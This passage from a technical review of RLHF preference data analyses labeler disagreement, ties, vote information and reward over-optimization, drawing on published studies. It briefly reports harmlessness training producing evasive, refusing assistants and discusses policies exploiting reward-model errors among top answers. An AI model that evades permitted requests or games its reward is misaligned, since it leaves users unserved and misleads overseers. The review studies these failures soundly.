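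"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes the goal of a "hostage negotiator" model, which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps persuade the user to drop it. Teaching this would require comparisons in which a good explanation beats a flat refusal, and others in which a persuasive explanation beats a clumsy one. More comparisons of the existing kind would mostly have taught the reward model to recognize more kinds of harmful replies.

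The link between the labeling rule and the evasive policies is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test by collecting the same data under the opposite rule. They partly solved the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the balance between the two goals also mattered. For future work, they proposed having crowdworkers choose the best possible response instead. In early versions of that experiment, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful reply, and often made errors as a result.

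## How often labelers disagree about strong answers

Even careful labelers who understand their instructions disagree about many pairs. Small gaps in quality alone would cause much of this disagreement, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts how much.

### What the Bradley–Terry model predicts

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. The difference between two random responses then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points, and the average gap is 1.13. If every gap were exactly 1.13, labelers would pick the better response 75.6% of the time. But gaps vary, and the logistic curve flattens as they grow, so the wide ones raise accuracy by less than the narrow ones lower it. Averaging the logistic function over all gaps gives 72.5%. (The 67.5% quoted earlier for random pairs applies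 when the gaps themselves, rather than the single responses, have a standard deviation of one point.)

In near-optimal pairs, both responses are in the top 1%, which starts 2.33 points above the average. Responses in this group exceed that cutoff by only 0.34 points on average, and two of them differ by about 0.32. Averaging the logistic function over these smaller gaps gives about 58%.

Two labelers agree less often than each picks the better response. If each independently picks it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can both be right or both be wrong. Averaged over all gaps, they agree on 64% of random pairs and 52% of near-optimal ones, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

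These figures depend on how widely quality varies. With a standard deviation of two points, labelers would pick the better response in about 83% of random pairs and 64% of near-optimal pairs. The calculation uses only the gap in quality between two responses, so two mediocre responses 0.32 points apart should divide labelers exactly as much as two excellent ones with the same gap. To show that strong answers are harder to judge for reasons beyond their smaller gaps, researchers would have to compare pairs with equal gaps at different levels of quality, but most published measurements change the gap and the level together.

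### Reward-model accuracy on close and strong pairs

The most detailed figures are on how often a reward model scores the labeler's chosen response higher than the other one. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of the Llama 2 data and sorted them by how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen response.

| Labeler's stated preference | Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | Safety model, safety data |
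|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The training method may have steepened this decline a little. The researchers trained the models to score two responses further apart when the labeler's preference was stronger, and found that this helped most on clearly different pairs.

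Reward-model accuracy sets a floor on how often labelers side with their own majority, apart from sampling error. This is because nobody can predict a single labeler's choice better than by naming the response that most labelers prefer. Actual agreement can be higher, since a model can fail on a pair that every labeler would judge the same way. For pairs marked "negligibly better," the floor is only about 55%, which leaves room for almost any level of agreement. Touvron and colleagues write that human agreement is also higher on more distinct pairs, but they give no figures.

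Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the initial models, 70% on those collected with best-of-n sampling, and 67% on those from models already trained with RLHF. They concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart, which fits their finding that accuracy fell on high-scoring pairs. Both results measure a reward model's accuracy rather than disagreement among labelers, and the RLHF models had supplied the fewest training comparisons, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy on their responses.

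Smaller gaps could explain the whole decline if reward models were well calibrated at every level of quality. A perfect reward model would be 74% accurate on pairs 1.05 points apart and 67% accurate on pairs 0.71 points apart. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, with accuracy closely following the logistic curve at each predicted gap. However, their reward models became less calibrated at higher scores.

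### How often people agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of some 320 test comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They did not separate pairs of strong answers from pairs of weak ones.

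*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study of summaries, reports how often people agreed on pairs of different difficulty. The easiest pairs had one summary written by a person and one from a model trained without reinforcement learning. The hardest had two summaries from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, both sampled at a setting that makes the output more varied. Researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs and 65% of the hardest. Labelers agreed with researchers on about 65% to 85% of pairs, but that range also reflects differences in the labelers' skill. All these figures exclude comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

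The hardest pairs probably contained better summaries than the supervised model produced, but both summaries in a pair came from one policy, so they were closer in quality. Touvron and colleagues found a similar pattern when three people judged each comparison between finished chat models. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was near the low end when two models won about equally often, as Llama 2's largest chat model and ChatGPT did, and near the high end when one model was clearly better.

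More recently, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested experts on stronger answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, five experts ranked research reports that AI systems had written in answer to computer-science questions. Two experts judged each set of reports, and they could declare ties. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs when comparing reports from the best and worst of six systems, but on only 55.3% when comparing reports from the two best. Because ties were allowed, guessing would have produced less than 50% agreement, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those for two-way choices. The two best systems were also versions of the same tool, and the analysis has no pair of similar but weak systems, so it can't show whether the strength of the reports mattered in addition to their similarity.

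In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to control answer quality by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then chose between answers at different levels, and they picked the one that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. In a subset of 300 comparisons, they preferred excellent answers to intermediate ones 74.4% of the time and to good ones 64.2% of the time.

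Length accounts for much of that success. The answer meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers therefore generated new versions of the lesser answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and showed the new pairs to the same lawyers. The share choosing the excellent answer over the good one fell from 64.2% to 45.0%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 54.6% of the time when both were the same length. This figure may understate how well they can tell the answers apart, since a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis.

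The lawyers also agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time when comparing the same two quality levels on the same task. They usually saw different versions of the answers, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between those versions.

### AI judges on strong pairs

Many developers now have a language model choose between responses. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, an AI judge scored each report on its relevance, coverage and citation quality. On pairs from the most distinct systems, it agreed with the experts 83.7% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. On pairs from the two best systems, it agreed with the experts 43.4% of the time, 12 points less than they agreed with each other.

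*JudgmentBench* offers some evidence in the other direction. When Yang and colleagues checked their quality levels with GPT-5.4, it picked excellent answers over good ones in 69 of 100 pairs and good answers over intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Separating excellent from good was therefore no harder for the model than separating good from intermediate. But the two gaps in quality may differ in size, and answer length may have influenced this judge too. On the pairs that the lawyers judged, GPT-5.4 picked the intended answer about 60% of the time, less often than the lawyers did.

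Other published figures for AI judges mix strong and weak pairs. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of research plans. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority 75.3% of the time. A majority vote is less noisy than one expert's choice, so agreement with a single expert should be lower.

How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate more than which judges it uses. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support responses, three AI judges agreed with each other 66–76% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 82–91% of the time on pairs that neither judge called a tie. The paper also cites an earlier study in which humans agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. Like accuracy on a filtered test set, an agreement rate that excludes ties provides little information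 about near-optimal pairs.

Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit when only one expert declared a tie raised agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit for every disagreement would have raised it only to 77.5%, so they must have used a more generous rule.

### Why labelers disagree

Disagreement between labelers has four main possible causes, and an agreement rate does not show which ones apply. Collecting more labels affects each cause differently.

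| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Labelers also make mistakes on easy pairs, and fewer when they slow down | Random slips cancel out, but a shared shortcut remains |
| A difference labelers cannot detect | Experts agree where others do not, or agreement rises once someone points out the difference | Little, unless labelers have at least a faint sense of the difference |
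| A true tie | Choices stay evenly split, even among informed experts | They confirm the tie |
| A difference in taste | Labelers repeat their own choices but differ from each other | They measure how opinion divides but do not settle it |

Asking the same person twice is the most direct way to separate differences in taste from other causes of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. If all comparisons were equally difficult, that rate would mean each person picks their favored side about 80% of the time. Labelers can therefore disagree often even when their tastes don't differ.

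Consistency was 73.9% (34 of 46 comparisons) when the original answer was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better." These samples are too small to establish the difference firmly. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons.

Labelers may choose inconsistently because they are careless, or because they looked closely and found little difference between the responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used records of what labelers read to investigate this. Labelers who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses at least twice. The researchers interpreted going back and forth as a sign of indecision, and it is hard to reconcile with carelessness.

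Comparing experts with lay raters can reveal differences that most labelers miss. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports how closely raters agreed on three qualities of emotional-support replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts agreed with each other at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, and lay raters at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The lay raters evidently missed something the experts could see, though the experts may also agree because they had the same training. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so averaging recovered part of what individual lay raters missed.

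Labelers miss some differences because checking takes work. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that these workers often preferred responses with broken web links. If most labelers make the same mistake, collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Discussion can reveal such differences. In the summary study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65–80% otherwise. This suggests that few of their disagreements were true ties or fixed differences in taste, although some of the agreement may have come from researchers persuading or deferring to each other.

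Hwang and colleagues found better evidence that some disagreement is a matter of taste. Their experts ranked reports and rated several aspects of each one, and the aspects that best predicted the rankings varied from expert to expert. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. In a follow-up, experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance. They were more likely to call the difference subjective when they had written the question themselves, and more likely to adopt the judge's answer when the question was less familiar. Greater expertise can therefore remove disagreement caused by labelers overlooking differences, while leaving disagreement about which differences matter.

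Experience seems to have had a related effect on the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. Those with four to seven years of practice chose the intended answer 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years chose it only 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have wanted something other than what the model's instructions described, or they may have been less swayed by length, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

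Even honest and careful people disagree in this way when they have to weigh one flaw against another. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to label summaries consistently when every summary had some deficiency, because one might be accurate but repetitive and another fluent but incomplete. They warned that averaging more labels would not resolve all of the ambiguity, and recommended less ambiguous tasks, such as identifying a problem with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst, but each can usually accept that the other has found a real one.

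The Bradley–Terry model treats all four causes of disagreement alike. Suppose 60% of labelers strongly prefer concise answers and 40% strongly prefer thorough ones. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 points in favor of concise answers, the same gap it would learn if every labeler had a weak preference for concise answers and chose them only 60% of the time. To tell these cases apart for near-optimal pairs, developers would have to show each pair to several labelers, ask each labeler again later, and record who chose what.

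### What forced choices do to ties

Many developers give labelers no way to declare a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyze what happens when people who see no difference have to choose anyway. They use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ × e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance of preferring B, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. θ is at least 1 and controls how readily labelers declare ties. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Labelers call two equally good responses a tie a third of the time at θ = 2 and two thirds of the time at θ = 5.

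Suppose A is one point better than B and θ is 2. Labelers prefer A 57.6% of the time, prefer B 15.5% of the time, and see a tie 26.9% of the time. If they have to choose and toss a coin for each tie, A wins 57.6% plus half of 26.9%, or 71.0%. A reward model that fits the ordinary formula to these choices learns a gap of log(0.710/0.290), or 0.90 points instead of 1. Discarding the ties instead raises A's share to 78.8% of the remaining comparisons and the learned gap to 1.31 points.

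Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices always make the learned gap smaller than the true one, by at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ). That limit is 0.22 points at θ = 2 and 0.96 at θ = 5. Smaller gaps shrink by a larger proportion. At θ = 5, very small gaps shrink by about 44% and a gap of four points by 23%. Near-optimal pairs usually have small gaps, so forced choices would make the reward model understate the differences between excellent answers by a larger proportion than those between excellent and poor ones. With enough data, the better response would still get the higher score.

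The proof assumes that labelers break ties at random. If labelers instead lean towards the better response when forced to choose, as NVIDIA's researchers hoped when they left out the tie option, the gap shrinks less than the formula predicts. If they lean towards the longer response, the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no tendency to favor whichever response came first or second, which rules out position as a shortcut among its labelers.

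A tie option also has a problem, because labelers differ widely in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and the researchers suspected that frequent ties were hiding real differences in quality. A single value of θ for all labelers would miss this variation.

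Liu and colleagues also tested a correction that estimates the lost part of each gap during training. On Anthropic's data, it raised the test accuracy of a very small, 160-million-parameter model from 53.3% to 60.4%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another. These gains do not prove that random choices on ties caused the original problem, because the correction changes the gap that training aims for, much as Meta's adjustment for strong preferences did.

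The researchers had no human tie labels, so they asked two language models to mark ties in the same data. One marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs (about 0.5%), and the other marked 3,553 (about 2%). Human labelers declared ties far more often in MultiPref. Anthropic's filter on weak preferences explains some of that difference, but the two models' counts differ fourfold, which makes either model a doubtful substitute for human labelers.

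## How much a close comparison teaches

Standard calculations with the Bradley–Terry model show that a label gives the most information about the size of the gap between two answers when the answers are equally good. But labelers need about 100 votes to establish which of two close answers is better, and only about eight when the gap is three times as wide.

### Information per label and votes per pair

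Let p be the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B, and count a vote as 1 for A and 0 for B. As the estimated gap between their scores rises, the log-probability of the recorded vote changes at a rate of (vote − p). This rate averages zero, and its variance, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information that one vote provides about the gap. It is 0.25 when the answers are equal and 0.018 when they are four points apart, about 14 times less. The better answer gets about 98% of votes at a gap of four and about 99% at a gap of five, so votes hardly distinguish these two gaps.

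After n votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). With a hundred votes, that is about 0.2 points for a gap of zero and about 0.75 for a gap of four.

To find the better answer, labelers can take a majority vote. The share of votes for the better answer averages p and varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority is right about 95% of the time when p lies 1.645 of these standard deviations above one half, which gives

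n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

At a gap of 1.1, labelers choose the better answer 75% of the time and n is about 8. At a gap of 0.33, they choose it 58% of the time and n is about 100. For small gaps the formula reduces to 10.8/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that no other way of using independent votes avoids this growth with 1/gap².

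Eight votes measure the gap of 0.33 slightly more precisely than the gap of 1.1, with standard errors of 0.72 and 0.82 points. But 0.72 is more than twice the smaller gap, so the error can easily reverse the estimated order.

Comparing each of the two close answers with a third, weaker one makes each vote more reliable, but if nothing else links the scores, ordering the two this way takes far more votes than comparing them directly. If they are 0.33 points apart, it takes about 510 votes when the third answer is one point worse and about 5,700 when it is four points worse. At four points, nearly every vote goes against the weak answer, so the votes reveal very little about the difference between the other two.

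### When comparisons share a reward model

Developers usually collect one vote on each of many thousands of pairs, rather than 100 votes on one pair, and rely on the reward model to combine them. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, the information a single vote gives about the weights is the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by itself, times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. A vote is therefore most useful when the answers' features differ a great deal and labelers are still divided. They compare pairs with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

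With a single feature of weight 1, the gap equals the difference in that feature, and the information about the weight is gap² × p(1 − p), which peaks at a gap of about 2.4.

| Gap | Labelers choose the better answer | Information about the gap itself | Votes to order the pair | Information about a shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 58% | 0.24 | About 100 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.19 | About 8 | 0.23 |
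| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.28 |

When quality depends on several features, two answers can be close in quality and still differ greatly. If one excellent answer is concise and another is thorough, labelers may split evenly, and their votes show how they weigh brevity against detail. Comparing two excellent answers that differ only in one synonym teaches almost nothing. Both pairs are near-optimal and close in quality, so the gap in quality alone does not determine how much a comparison teaches.

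Combining many votes also makes individual errors less damaging. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the resulting reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy. The reversals mostly pulled predicted probabilities towards 50% without changing which answer scored higher. However, they affected easy and close pairs alike, whereas natural errors occur mainly on close ones.

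### The case for wide gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested the effect of dropping the close pairs. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, used it to estimate the gap in each training pair, and trained a second reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained policies against these reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The table shows how often the policy's answer won.

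| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Both subset columns show the best result from several subset sizes, which gives them some advantage over the full dataset. But wide-gap subsets also beat random ones by 6 to 9 points, so the choice of pairs mattered.

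It is less clear why filtering mattered, because the reward models had similar accuracy on the test set. Filtering raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeled choice, so it made the models more confident without making them more accurate. If the researchers did not rescale the scores, wider score gaps would also have weakened the effect of the KL penalty during training, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

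The filter probably removed wrong labels as well as close pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. Reward models trained on the smallest gaps first fell below 50% accuracy. Correctly labeled close pairs should have left accuracy at chance or better.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument, weaker than the experiment, that wide gaps bring the ordinary loss closer to the loss that unlimited labels would give. For a single pair, the squared difference between these losses is (1 − p)² × gap², which is zero for a tie and largest at a gap of about 1.3. The published formula multiplies the average of (1 − p)² by the average of gap², as if the two were unrelated, so it doesn't show that close pairs contribute little to the difference.

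Performance also declined when the researchers kept less than about half of the data. They suspect that the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference.

Sun and colleagues favor wide gaps because labelers make fewer mistakes on them. They prove that when quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for each prompt, labelers are right at least as often on average when comparing responses to different prompts as when comparing responses to the same prompt. They tested this using existing reward models as simulated labelers that made more errors as the gap narrowed. Across six language models and two datasets, 40,000 comparisons of responses to different prompts produced better reward models than 40,000 comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

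In a further test, they scored ten responses to each prompt and trained reward models on comparisons of only the middle two. These models often failed to improve best-of-n sampling. Comparing the highest-scoring response with the lowest avoided this problem and left little need for comparisons between prompts. The average score gap was similar for random pairs and middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness.

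This shows that a model can learn very little from a dataset made up entirely of close pairs of middling answers when each pair gets one noisy vote. The experiment did not test close pairs of excellent answers, or a mixture of close and wide pairs. The simulated labelers also had an advantage over people, because they could score a recipe and a legal summary on the same scale.

In the same paper, the researchers conclude that labelers should compare answers that are relatively close in reward, because errors in predicted probabilities distort the score gap less when the gap is small. The error in the estimated gap is the error in the predicted probability p divided by p(1 − p). If the reward model misjudges the probability by one percentage point, its estimate of the gap is off by 0.04 points near a tie and by 0.57 points at a gap of four. Wide gaps reduce labeling errors but make the remaining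 ones more damaging to the estimated scores.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it defines high-contrast pairs by how dissimilar the two responses' embeddings are, not by how much they differ in quality. With training sets of the same size, high-contrast pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference at one billion or more. A larger model may need less contrast because it already represents small differences in text, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

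### Margin, connectivity and between mass

The case for keeping closer pairs depends on how the comparisons in a dataset relate to one another. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) shows that the error in ranking a fixed set of items depends on which items are compared and how widely their quality varies. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend this idea to reward models in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, using two quantities, margin and connectivity.

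The margin of a pair is the difference between the scores its two behaviors would get from a reward function learned from unlimited data of a given kind. If the error in the learned difference is smaller than the margin, the pair is still ranked correctly.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain the comparisons that matter in a test. Take two candidate reward models and find how much they disagree about the gaps in each set of pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

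average squared disagreement on training pairs / average squared disagreement on test pairs

over all candidate models. The earlier example with four responses has a connectivity of zero, because its two reward models agreed exactly on the compared pairs but disagreed by six points about A against C.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a margin of k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity). More data reduces the penalty. The bound is for the worst case, so a poorly connected dataset can still give high accuracy.

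In a synthetic test with 16 items, researchers varied how good the rejected items tended to be. Connectivity was low when those items were almost always very bad or almost always very good. A dataset containing only near-optimal pairs would therefore leave the rest of the quality range unconstrained.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback.

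| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a human preference dataset, had the smallest margins but outperformed both safety-oriented datasets. Connectivity helps explain this, although there are only four datasets and they also differ in subject matter. PKU-SafeRLHF was no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

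*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same researchers, shows that developers change both quantities when they choose N, the number of responses from which they pick the best. In the simplest case, they compare the best of N responses with a separate random response. Let F(A) be the share of the policy's responses that are no better than A. When every individual text is rare, the researchers' result reduces to

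margin between A and B = (N − 1) × log(F(A)/F(B))

Every margin increases with N and also depends on the between mass, F(A) − F(B), which is the share of the policy's responses whose quality lies between A and B. With N at 16, a response at the 99th percentile has a margin of 10.2 over the median response. A response at the 99.9th percentile has a margin of 0.14 over one at the 99th, because only 0.9% of responses lie between them. If the policy rarely generates responses between A and B, the margin is tiny even when the difference matters a great deal to users.

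Meanwhile, connectivity shrinks as N grows, because more of the comparisons involve the same few top responses. The conflict is extreme when the rejected response is the worst of another 16 responses. The two near-optimal responses then have a theoretical margin of about 35 points, because the lesser one is far more likely than the better one to be the worst of its group. But even the lesser one is the worst in only about one in 10³⁰ of the groups that contain it. A model could learn the distinction from unlimited data, but no real dataset would include the necessary comparisons.

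The experiments partly confirm the trade-off. On synthetic data, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

On UltraFeedback, a small N eventually matched a larger one as comparisons increased, but never outperformed it. The researchers suggest that connectivity mattered less there because the test pairs did not cover all possible responses evenly. With automated labels, a small N still saved work, since 8,192 comparisons at N = 2 matched 2,048 at N = 16 with half as many generated responses.

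### Why adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy

One result from these experiments seems to count against collecting more excellent answers. The researchers built comparisons from different mixes of responses, favoring or avoiding a 30-percentile band of reward-model scores. They drew four responses at a time, compared the best with a random one of the others, and trained on 512 comparisons. Favoring the top band, from the 70th percentile up, lowered accuracy on all three test sets, which covered safety, mathematical reasoning and general instructions. The drop was substantial on the safety test, where favoring low-scoring responses gave the best result.

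The test sets explain much of this. The researchers say the safety comparisons that matter are between harmful and acceptable responses. For these pairs, more mediocre responses increase the between mass, and more excellent ones reduce it.

The reasoning test used grade-school math problems and paired a random correct solution with the highest-scoring incorrect one. The researchers required the correct solution to score at least two points higher, which removed the closest pairs. Because every pair contained a wrong answer, the test never compared two correct solutions for clarity or elegance.

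The general test used UltraFeedback pairs, relabeled by a reward model. If those pairs follow the dataset's usual rule of matching the best response with a random one, few of them contain two near-optimal responses. The researchers do not report how many do.

The training data could hardly have taught such distinctions either. Under the sampling procedure they describe, favoring the top band means that the original best 1% of responses make up about 2.3% of the sample. The 512 comparisons would then include, on average, only about 0.5 near-optimal pairs. The experiment mostly added pairs of good responses, replacing comparisons that the tests required.

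The result matters to developers with few labels who need a reward model to catch bad answers. But it provides almost no evidence about whether near-optimal pairs help a reward model rank near-optimal answers, and the between-mass formula predicts that they would. Suppose a generator produced only responses from the old policy's best 1%. Responses at the old 99.5th and 99.9th percentiles would then be at the new 50th and 90th, and with N = 2, the margin between them would grow from 0.004 to 0.59.

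### Whether easy comparisons are enough

A reward model trained only on easy comparisons can rank excellent answers correctly if the same features determine quality at every level. For example, a model that has learned to prefer an answer with five factual errors to one with ten, and an answer with one error to one with five, may also prefer an answer with no errors to one with a single error. The shared-weight calculation supports this, since a comparison with a gap of four gives more information about a shared weight than one with a gap of 0.33.

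Comparisons between weak and excellent answers are less likely to teach a reward model about differences that appear only among strong answers. For example, if every weak proof fails in its first step, comparing weak proofs with excellent ones may not teach the model to check the last step.

Easy comparisons also do little to refine a reward model's scores for the best answers. Suppose a bad answer truly scores 0, a good one 4 and an excellent one 6, but a reward model gives both the good and excellent answers a 4. It already predicts that the excellent answer will beat the bad one 98% of the time, close to the true rate of 99.8%. One direct comparison between the excellent and good answers provides, on average, as much evidence against the mistaken scores as 31 comparisons between the excellent and bad ones. If a decent answer that scores 2 replaces the bad one, about 4.5 comparisons provide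 the same evidence. Comparisons with intermediate answers can therefore provide much of the evidence needed when direct comparisons are hard to obtain.

A feature can also help at one level of quality and mislead at another. Added detail may separate a complete answer from a careless one, but be padding in an answer that is already complete. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a benchmark, RM-Bench, that tests for related failures using small injected errors and responses restyled to look more polished. A reward model scores well only if it rewards substance over style. According to *RightDiff*, the widely used RewardBench rarely exposes these weaknesses, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model can rank excellent answers.

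Labelers may also notice some differences more readily than others. Xing models this by multiplying each true gap by an attention factor. With a factor of 0.3, a true gap of 1.1 has the same effect on votes as a gap of 0.33, so finding the better answer takes about 100 votes instead of eight. With a factor of zero, each answer is equally likely to win a vote, so no number of votes reveals the better one.

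Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most labelers prefer the better answer in every pair. In an example from the paper, the true scores of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is easy to see and A's is not. If labelers compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores put B above A.

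Without direct comparisons between A and B, the fitted scores put B ahead by 1.6 points, and more votes comparing either one with C would not correct the mistake. Comparing A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs corrects the order. So a close comparison can be worth collecting even though labelers get it wrong 40% of the time.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena and found that they deviated from any single set of scores by more than chance would produce. The deviation was small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and may have come from combining votes on different prompts rather than from uneven attention.

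## Why errors among the best answers matter in training

Training moves a policy towards high-scoring responses, where preference data are thinnest, because the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response's starting probability by e^(score/β). Suppose the starting policy's responses have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.02. Training then multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0.5, by e^25, or about 72 billion. About 39% of the trained policy's responses come from the starting policy's top-scoring 1%, and 99% come from its top tenth. Two random responses from the trained policy both belong to that top 1% about 15% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the starting policy.

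A reward model's mistakes about the small set of best answers can lead to over-optimization, in which its scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Zhang and colleagues argue that over-optimization "primarily arises" from errors in this high-reward region and support the claim with a theorem.

### The theorem and its premises

The theorem starts from the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. It therefore describes where perfect training would end, and leaves out the route.

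It measures a response's true quality by its percentile among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The quality of the starting policy's responses is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any policy's average quality equals its win rate, the chance that one of its responses beats a random response from the starting policy.

The learned score must depend only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. Learned scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model can therefore put responses in the wrong order, but it can't change how the scores are distributed.

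Under these premises, the KL divergence depends only on β. For small β it is about log(1/β) − 1, which gives 2.9 when β is 0.02. Good and bad reward models move the policy equally far, so their win rates are directly comparable. If q(u) is the true quality of responses with learned score u, then

win rate = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A correct reward model has q(u) = u, and the win rate is almost exactly 1 − β, or 98%.

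If the reward model reverses the order of the top tenth of responses, the best response gets a score of 0.9, the response at the 90th percentile gets a score of 1, and q(u) becomes 1.9 − u for scores above 0.9. Nearly all the weight in the integral is on those scores, so the win rate falls to about 92%. Reversing the bottom tenth instead changes the win rate by about two parts in 10²¹.

The same formula gives win rates for other errors and other strengths of optimization.

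| Error in the learned ranking | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9) | β = 0.005 (KL 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 90.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 64.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Top tenth in random order | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Top tenth reversed | 89.0% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

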